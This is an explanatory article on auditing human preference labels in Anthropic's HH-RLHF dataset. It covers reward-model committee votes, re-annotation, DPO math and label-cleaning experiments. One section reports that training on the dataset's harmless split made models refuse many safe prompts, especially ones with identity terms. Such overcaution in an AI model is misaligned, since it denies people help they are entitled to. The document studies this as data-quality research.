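# Auditing the reliability of human preference data for aligning language models

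## What preference data is and how models are trained on it

Preference data records which of two answers from a language model people judged to be better. Developers use it late in training, after a model has learned to produce fluent text, to steer the model towards answers that people find helpful and away from harmful ones. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), first released in October 2024 under another title, Yeh, Wang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how often a human label is a poor guide to the better answer, what causes the bad labels, and whether cleaning them up gives a better model.

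Most training methods use the labels without questioning them. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* criticizes the research literature for a similar neglect, since much of it focuses on what to optimize and pays little attention to how the data is made. Yeh and colleagues argue that even a well-designed algorithm can fail if its labels are flawed. That is plausible, but their argument doesn't separate whether a label is wrong from whether changing or removing it improves the model. A wrong label may do little damage, and removing doubtful labels may also discard honest differences of taste.

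This data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One response recommends a slow, controlled introduction, with a safe place for each animal. The other cites a made-up statistic and recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reproduces the instructions given to its annotators, which include both responses as examples. An annotator who follows those instructions picks the first response. The finished pair records only that choice, not the reason for it or whether it was easy.

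### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The Wisconsin group audited HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues built, because it is the most popular open dataset of its kind. HH stands for helpful and harmless, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described below.

The annotators for HH-RLHF were paid online workers. About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification, and most of the rest came from the freelance platform Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers for agreement with other people's labels. The core group later settled at around 30, and a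 larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did mostly adversarial tasks, so a good part of the dataset reflects the judgement of a few dozen people.

Each worker chatted with a model through a web page. At every turn the page showed two responses, and the worker chose one and continued from it, so a typical conversation produced about four pairs. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* response, which made the conversation increasingly harmful. Training a harmless model requires reversing that label, and Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes the label simply as marking the response that the worker deemed more helpful or harmless. Bai and colleagues came to regret the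 design because they believe it made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have workers steer conversations in the better direction.

The collection had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, in three batches. A basic 52-billion-parameter model generated the responses for 44,000 of the helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons. For another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, the responses came from a system that generated several candidates, most often 16, and used an early scoring model to select among them. The remaining 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, used responses from models already trained on human feedback, which the researchers updated about once a week.

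Anthropic deliberately left the two key words loosely defined. For the most part, the researchers write, they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task did warn against invented facts and websites, and asked workers to check specific claims. The researchers did not expect much checking in practice, and they report that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

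Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The instructions told them to press a button near the middle of the scale if two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. A comparison between two bad answers was therefore dropped only if the worker chose the weakest preference. If the worker chose a slightly stronger one, the comparison counted as much as one with a strong preference.

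On about 320 test examples, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the label about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers call this agreement poor by the standards of similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unusually hard. With so few examples, the figure could be off by about five percentage points in either direction by chance.

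The 63% agreement rate implies a noise rate (the share of labels that point the wrong way) of 37% only if the researchers were always right. If the researchers and the labelers erred equally often and independently of each other, an error rate of about 25% each would produce the same agreement. Where the choice is a matter of taste, there is no correct answer, so errors can't be counted. Bai and colleagues met a related difficulty when they had workers review one another's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choices they faced were harder.

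### From labels to scores

To train on such choices, a developer needs a rule that connects them to some measure of quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as the starting point of their own method. Each response to a prompt has a score, $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

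$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the careful advice about the dog and cat scores 1.5 and the invented statistic scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the formula predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 will choose the careful advice. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

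The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, so the other 27 annotators are consistent with it, and a label that goes against the higher score is not necessarily a mistake. But the model cannot record why people disagreed. A careless group and a group with two settled but opposite tastes can both split 73 to 27, which results in the same gap in score.

Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a network to estimate them. This is the reward model (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model). It usually starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs:

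$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours the careful advice. If the annotator reverses the label by mistake, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores or, given enough such labels, reverses it.

Bai and colleagues tested how well the formula's probabilities matched real choices. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated. When they gave a response a 73% chance of being preferred, workers chose it about 73% of the time. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident. These results are more reassuring about the formula than about the labels, because calibration here measures how well a model predicts annotators' choices, and a model can predict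 those accurately even when they are mistakes.

In standard RLHF, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective also penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting version, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

### Direct preference optimization

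Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the Wisconsin group used for its main training experiments, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the same goal, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the fact that the best possible model for that goal has an exact formula. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

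They then turned the formula round. If the reward determines the best model, the best model also reveals the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. That leftover term would be very expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the *difference* between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

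$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The difference between the two logarithms in $s(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$, this difference serves as the reward. The penalty for drift enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, so it has no separate term.

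Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, as in the Wisconsin experiments, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. The difference between these changes is 10. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, so the loss is 0.31, as in the reward model example.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implied reward minus the chosen one's. The weight is small when the model already orders the pair as the label does, and large when it orders the pair the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. However, a disagreement between model and label gets a large weight whether the model or the annotator has the order wrong. In the example, the weight is 0.27 with the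 correct label and 0.73 with the label reversed, so the mislabelled pair gets almost three times the weight.

Labels can also affect training through the reference model. If no suitable starting model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by training on the chosen responses, so any bad response among them influences it too.

The loss does not account for how sure annotators were. Huang, Zong and colleagues object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that DPO and similar methods typically treat a pair on which annotators split the same way as a unanimous one. Anthropic had some of this information for HH-RLHF but did not use it when it gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

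### Random and systematic errors

How much labeling errors matter depends on whether they are random or tend to favor the same kind of response. Suppose annotators press the wrong button on one pair in five, whatever the pair contains. The careful advice, which should win 73% of comparisons, now wins 64%, and the gap in score that a reward model would fit shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. The careful advice still ranks higher, and with enough data it would do so at any rate of random errors below one half. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging over many random errors would have that effect, although a sample of 320 is weak evidence.

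Systematic errors push labels in a consistent direction. Suppose the careful advice is still one point better on content, but it sounds hesitant, and annotators treat a confident tone as worth 1.5 points. The answer with the invented statistic then leads by half a point and wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the reward model more likely to learn this wrong ranking, and the language model would learn to sound confident.

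Hosking and colleagues (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors annotators perceive. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output disproportionately more assertive. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often put more weight on length, or on agreement with the user, than on factual correctness, and traces much of the problem to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw something similar in their own reward model, which scored a polished but subtly false account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". This is weaker evidence of errors in the labels, because the researchers wrote the false answer by hand and had trained the reward model only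 on text from other models.

Random labeling errors are easier for an audit to find than systematic ones. A second annotator will catch many random slips, but if both annotators overrate confident prose, the second will confirm the first's bad label.

### The two versions of the Wisconsin paper

The Wisconsin audit's entry on the preprint server arXiv has held two rather different papers. Version 1, from October 2024, contains the audit, in which eight public reward models vote on the human labels and people then examine a sample. It also describes Source-Aware Cleaning, a rule for reversing, removing or keeping doubtful labels, and reports the experiments that test it.

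Since May 2025 the same entry has held a position paper, which Yeh and colleagues published at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues more broadly for attention to the data behind alignment, and covers additional problems such as preferences that change over time and feedback from AI systems instead of people. Its main text keeps the audit's six sources of unreliability but leaves out the cleaning experiments and the percentages from the reward models' votes. It suggests better data cleaning as a direction for future research, so readers who want the evidence for Source-Aware Cleaning need version 1.

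## Audits of the labels: reward models, second annotators and dataset reviews

Checking a label requires a second judgment of the same pair, and paying people to judge some 160,000 pairs would be expensive. The first version of the Wisconsin paper, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), therefore used reward models for most of the second judgments.

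### The committee's votes

The committee consists of eight public reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Each member scored both responses in every pair. A member sided with the human label if the chosen response got the higher score, and the agreement score $v$ counts the members that did so:

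$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}\big[r_j(x, y_w) > r_j(x, y_l)\big]$$

Here $r_j$ is the score from member $j$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Yeh and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups by this score.

| Members siding with the label | Helpful split | Harmless split | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
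| One to three | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| Four to seven | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All eight | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

Most of the committee disagreed with about 26% of the labels (39% in the harmless split and 21% in the helpful split). Four–four ties count as agreement with the label.

In one pair where no member agreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. Pairs in the one-to-three group are often less clear-cut. In one, a user asks which dog breed is the smallest. The chosen response says it doesn't know, and the rejected one asks whether the user has a specific dog in mind.

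If two responses are equally poor, each committee member's vote may be a coin toss. With eight independent coin tosses, one to three members would agree with the label for 36% of such pairs, and none would agree for only 0.4%. The 7% of labels that the whole committee opposed are therefore much stronger evidence of error than the 19% that one to three members supported.

### The second annotators

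To learn what explained the votes, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each group, half from each split, and had three annotators each judge all 160. The annotators could answer "chosen is better", "rejected is better", "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained each of the 480 judgements in writing. Like Anthropic's workers, they received no strict definition of "better".

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

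$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is how often two annotators gave a pair the same label, and $\bar P_e$ is how often they would have done so by picking labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If annotators use four labels equally often, they agree by chance 25% of the time, so an actual agreement rate of 55% gives a kappa of 0.4. The groups in the study ranged from "fair" (above 0.2) to "moderate" (above 0.4).

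In each group, the three annotators gave three different labels to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. Three annotators choosing uniformly at random among four labels would all differ 37.5% of the time, so these annotators did much better than chance. But a majority requires only two annotators to agree, and the third disagreed often enough to keep the kappas modest.

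The human majorities broadly agreed with the committee. In groups with higher agreement scores, the majority verdict was more often "chosen is better" and less often "rejected is better". Kappa was higher in the harmless split, probably because annotators often agreed that both responses were bad. A reward model's output cannot indicate this, which helps explain why the committee's members disagreed so much on that split.

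The researchers took 40 pairs from every group regardless of its size, so percentages in the sample don't apply to the dataset as a whole. Each combination of group and split contained only 20 pairs, so a single pair changes a result by five percentage points.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues then read the annotators' notes on three sets of doubtful pairs and assigned each pair a cause. Each column below shows one set and adds up to 100%.

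| Source | No member agreed, and the annotators' majority also opposed the label | Majority said "both are bad" | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

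A mislabel is a clear mistake, as with the dog's Christmas present, but the paper's main example is less clear than the main text suggests. There, a user who likes board games for a date asks for "other activities", and the chosen response offers only more board games. In the appendix, the user's actual words are "any others", which could mean other board games. The researchers still count the label as wrong because the chosen response doesn't name any games either.

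Annotators may disagree because a question is subjective and has no single best answer. For example, when a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. Annotators may also value different qualities in a response. When a user asks how to get laundry cleaner, one response asks follow-up questions and the other gives general advice straight away. Annotators with different thresholds may also see the same strengths and flaws but disagree about how much they matter. One annotator may consider two weak answers about meeting people in a new city equally bad, while another sees a slight difference in quality.

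With the last two sources, neither response is a good choice. Both may explain how to cheat in an exam, or both may go off topic and discuss television shows.

The 64% figure for mislabels is based on at most 40 pairs. The rounded percentages are consistent with a total of 33, of which 21 were mislabels. If so, about half of the 40 sampled pairs with no committee agreement were clear mislabels, which extrapolates to somewhat under 4% of the whole dataset. The true share is probably higher, because the analysis left out pairs in the other groups where the annotators agreed that the rejected response was better.

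### How far to trust the committee

Yeh and colleagues list HH-RLHF in their appendix as training data for five of the eight reward models. This weakens their argument that public reward models are better suited to this audit than models trained on HH-RLHF itself because they are less likely to have absorbed its errors. The eight models also have a lot in common. Three started from Llama 3 8B and four from Mistral 7B, and at least six trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by AI models.

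Training on HH-RLHF would lead members to agree with some of its bad labels, so the audit would miss those errors. A shared bias, such as one toward long answers, would lead them to disagree with the same correct labels, so the audit would also report errors that aren't there. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Some members were also inaccurate on close comparisons. On RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where random guessing would score 50%, the best member scored 76.8%, four scored below 60% and the weakest scored 50.7%. All eight scored at least 96.9% on the ordinary chat comparisons, but many pairs in HH-RLHF are close, so the hard set is probably the better guide to their accuracy on that dataset.

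The researchers acknowledge that reward models may not match true human preferences, but argue that a committee dilutes the bias of any one model. This is true of independent mistakes. If eight independent models each erred 35% of the time, they would all be wrong together on about two pairs in 10,000, so chance mistakes can't explain unanimous opposition to 7% of the labels. But a committee can't correct a bias that all eight models share. The re-annotation is the better defence, since the judgments of people who assessed the pairs afresh broadly tracked the committee's, though 160 pairs is a small sample.

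Reward models have improved considerably since. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 89.7% on the hard comparisons. ArmoRM, the committee's strongest member, had fallen to 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard by September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A committee assembled today would make fewer mistakes on close calls, but it would still have difficulty with matters of taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict individual people's preferences, even the best model scored below 76% in every domain.

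### Other estimates for the same dataset

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that had been trained on HH-RLHF. An earlier version, without that training, matched the labels on 57% of the 160,800 pairs. The later version matched them on 74%, so its ordering still differed from 26% of the labels it was trained on. These mismatches include 8% of the pairs on which the earlier version had matched the label.

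The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. It marked both responses the same way in 73% of pairs, and the researchers also often found the responses indistinguishable when they read them. Where GPT-4 Turbo marked the responses differently, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked the same way as the label, but in only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the opposite way. Separately trained models thus disagree with many of the same labels. That could mean the labels are wrong, or that the models apply a shared standard of helpfulness that the workers did not.

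In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of preference labels. They showed it each pair beside a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict with it, and asked whether either label was at fault. The judge could answer that neither was. It faulted 14.9% of randomly drawn training pairs and 32.4% of pairs that the team's screening method had flagged as suspicious.

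The verdicts depend heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues gave the test set's comparisons to judges from three companies, all three gave the same verdict on only 48%. Gemini by itself found 191 errors in the test set, while at least two judges confirmed 118 and all three confirmed 38. When asked simply which response was better, recent language models disagreed with about 37% of the test labels. On a different sample, Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with the crowdworkers about as often.

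Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, software that flags examples whose labels conflict with a trained classifier's predictions, and it flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF. But their total of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of pairs in the dataset, so they evidently counted individual responses. The flagged responses could belong to anywhere from 39% to 78% of pairs, depending on how often both responses in a pair were flagged.

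| Audit | What conflicted with the label | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | All eight committee members | Pairs | 7.1% |
| Song and colleagues | An AI judge, on random training pairs | Pairs | 14.9% |
| Yeh and colleagues | At least five committee members | Pairs | 25.8% |
| Revel and colleagues | A reward model trained on the labels | Pairs | 26% |
| Song and colleagues | Recent language models, on test pairs | Pairs | About 37% |
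| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab | Single responses | 39.0% |

None of these figures is a noise rate, and much of the difference between them comes from how each method handles pairs of nearly equal responses. A model that has to pick a winner will contradict the label on about half of these pairs. If they made up half the dataset, the model would contradict 25% of the labels even if every other label were right. A judge that can leave a label unchanged, or a rule that requires all eight votes to agree, gives a lower figure.

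Cleanlab's count has another problem. HH-RLHF labels are relative, so a chosen response can be bad and still be better than the rejected one. Such a response looks mislabelled when judged alone, even though the comparison is correct.

### Correct labels on bad responses

Such pairs are common in the harmless split. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 randomly drawn conversations, each ending with the response a worker had chosen as less harmful. They judged 11.8% of these responses acceptable, meaning that the model declined on safety grounds or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. Only one person judged each conversation, so the study has no measure of agreement, but with proportions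 this uneven, the overall finding would hold even if many of the judgments were wrong.

To see what a model learns from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO. They picked older models without extensive safety training so they could attribute any new caution to the dataset. They tested the trained models on XSTest, a benchmark that contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones that a model might wrongly refuse. Models trained only on the helpful split refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts. Adding the harmless split raised that rate to between 44% and 63%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%.

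Some of these apparent refusals were probably just confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but they noticed that models now also apologized for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful split alone.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that contained the term "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The researchers suspected that the model had linked some identity terms with harm, since words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless split. They removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms and retrained the models.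 Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts.

An audit for mislabels would miss these problems, because every label involved could be correct. Reversing a label doesn't help when both responses are bad. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset's original study, and found that half say making models safer makes them less helpful. The team attributes some of that loss to poor data and oversimplified goals.

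### Disagreement as information

The case against treating disagreement as error is strongest where several people have labelled the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two such datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly.

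They then examined samples of the disagreements and recorded the causes, allowing several per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Vague prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. For example, annotators can disagree and both be right when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53.

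This fits the Wisconsin results better than it might seem from the 64% figure for mislabels. When the Wisconsin annotators disagreed with one another, subjective questions, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of the cases and mislabels for 2%. Mislabels were the main cause only where the committee and most of the annotators had disagreed with the label.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect disagreement among people. The two responses in a contested pair should get similar scores, so they measured how well the gap between scores separated contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better, at up to 0.65, and were about as accurate in picking the preferred response. The AI judge they tested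 showed the same weakness as the standard reward models, naming a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

A unanimous vote against a label in the committee audit doesn't prove that the worker made a mistake, because eight standard reward models can all score the same response higher in a pair that splits people evenly. Reversing the label in such a case replaces one person's preference with the models' ranking. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects more broadly that discarding disagreement as error erases the variety of human values, but it concedes that error and real differences in values are hard to tell apart in practice.

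Some dissenting annotators have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion. In two preference datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Asking the same person twice would help distinguish real preferences, which should produce the same answer again, from slips and improvised opinions, which often won't. HH-RLHF can't be used for this test because it has only one label for each pair.

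## Cleaning experiments: removing or reversing doubtful labels

After an audit flags a label, a developer can keep the pair, remove it, or reverse the label so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. The best choice depends on why the label is unreliable.

### The Source-Aware Cleaning rule

Yeh and colleagues tried to match the action to the likely cause. Their rule, Source-Aware Cleaning (SAC), looks only at the committee's vote and the split:

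| Members siding with the label | Helpful split | Harmless split |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reverse | Reverse |
| One to three | Keep | Remove |
| Four or more | Keep | Keep |

The researchers reversed labels with no supporting votes because mislabeling was the main problem in that group. They removed pairs in the harmless split with one to three votes because both responses were often bad, so ranking either one higher would teach the model nothing useful. In the helpful split, the same vote counts more often reflected differences in taste, which the researchers wanted to preserve.

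The rule reverses about 80 of 1,000 harmless pairs and removes 309, while of 1,000 helpful pairs it reverses about 68 and removes none. Across the dataset, that comes to roughly 11,400 reversals and 13,200 removals, leaving the other 85% of pairs unchanged. Yeh and colleagues call the result HH-Clean and announced its public release. Anyone with the hardware could rebuild it, since seven of the eight reward models each need less than five hours on a single graphics card to score the whole dataset, and the largest needs 20.

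Reversing labels is riskier than removing them. Nobody checks the individual pairs, and only about half of the pairs with no committee support in the audit's sample were clear mislabels. Many of the other reversals probably replace one doubtful label with another.

### The 2024 results

To test the rule, Yeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it further with DPO. They did this with the original data, HH-Clean, and the output of ten other cleaning rules. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied against the model trained on the original data 77% of the time. With three other training methods (IPO, SLiC and KTO), the rate was between 71% and 73%.

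A win-tie rate counts ties as successes, so a rate above 50% does not by itself show improvement. If a judge gave two models the same grade on every prompt, each would have a win-tie rate of 100% against the other. The 77% means that the HH-Clean model lost on 23 of the 100 prompts. It did better than the uncleaned model if it won on more than 23, that is, if fewer than 54 of the comparisons were ties. With only 100 prompts, chance alone could move the figure by about eight points either way. GPT-4o was also instructed to consider depth and level of detail, which may favour longer answers.

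The paper also gives accuracies of 72% for the original data and 83% for the cleaned data. These come from different test sets, so the difference may only mean that one test set was easier.

A more informative measure is the average score that a separate reward model, not on the committee, gave to each model's responses. The uncleaned data led to an average reward of 5.30 and Source-Aware Cleaning to 7.32. The ten rival rules consist of five ways to flag a label, each with two treatments:

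| Labels flagged | Average reward if removed | Average reward if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No committee member agrees | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| Three members or fewer agree | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| One chosen committee member disagrees | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| A reward model trained on the same data disagrees | 5.80 | 5.41 |

Reversing every label with three votes or fewer scored 7.40, higher than Source-Aware Cleaning, even though this much cruder rule ignores the causes. Removing the labels that a single reward model opposed scored 7.22, so a committee of eight may not be necessary. For this test, the researchers used the committee member that agreed most often with HH-RLHF's labels. A model trained on the labels may have absorbed many of their errors, which would explain the weak results in the last row.

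Roughly two-thirds of the improvement from Source-Aware Cleaning came with its removals. Reversing only the labels with no support gives an average of 6.00 in the table. Source-Aware Cleaning makes the same reversals and also removes some 13,000 harmless pairs, which raises the average to 7.32.

That fits the idea that pairs of bad responses do the most damage, but the smaller share of harmless pairs could also explain it. The removals cut the harmless split from about 26% of the dataset to 20%, and Chehbouni and colleagues had found that this split makes models refuse many safe requests. A model that refuses less could score higher even if the removed pairs were no worse than the ones that stayed. Removing 13,000 harmless pairs at random would have distinguished the two explanations, but none of the ten rival rules did this.

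### PrefCleanBench

The following year, two members of the Wisconsin group, Yeh and Li (2025), ran a much larger comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*. They tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on harmful prompts and was labeled by people and AI together. They named the benchmark PrefCleanBench and published code for every method. The 13 methods don't include the full SAC rule, since each applies one treatment to everything it flags.

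Six of the methods are based on the 2024 rivals. Two use GPT-4o's verdicts, and four use a new committee of six stronger reward models to flag labels by either unanimous or majority vote. Five other methods do not rely on judgments of which response is better. Two of these keep 6,000 prompts selected for complexity or diversity, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

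The remaining two methods use reward-gap scoring, which comes from Binghai Wang and colleagues' *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). The developer trains several reward models on the dataset itself, with different random starting points, and averages the gap between the two scores. With eight models, as in PrefCleanBench, this is:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\big[r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big]$$

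A strongly negative gap means that the models rank the rejected response above the chosen one even after training on the opposite label. The method flags a fixed share of pairs with the lowest gaps, whether or not that many labels are bad. Averaging across the eight models reduces random variation between training runs, but it doesn't remove errors that all eight learn from the dataset. Yeh and Li tried shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, which gives this method an advantage over those that were tried only once.

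The main experiments again trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. This table shows the average reward, followed by the win-tie rate against the uncleaned model on 200 prompts:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65%) | 8.48 (77%) | 6.83 (75%) |
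| Reverse if most disagree | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Remove if all disagree | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52%) |
| Reverse if all disagree | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42%) |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 (76%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78%) | 6.52 (55%) |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. It also usually raised the average reward when Yeh and Li varied the training method or the base model. It did so in 30 of 32 cases across eight training methods and four datasets, and in 15 of 20 cases across five base models. None of the failures were on HH-RLHF, and most were on HelpSteer2, the smallest dataset, which has fewer than 9,000 training pairs before any are removed.

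In the PKU-SafeRLHF column, three treatments halved the average reward but still had win-tie rates between 52.5% and 55.5%. A win-tie rate slightly above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a treatment helped.

A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in average reward is also weak evidence that one cleaning rule is better than another. The 2024 paper and PrefCleanBench both trained Llama-3-8B on uncleaned HH-RLHF with nearly the same settings and scored the results with the same reward model, yet one average was 5.30 and the other 6.00. Different test prompts or a different batch size could account for this, but that would mean small changes in setup can shift the average by more than 0.3.

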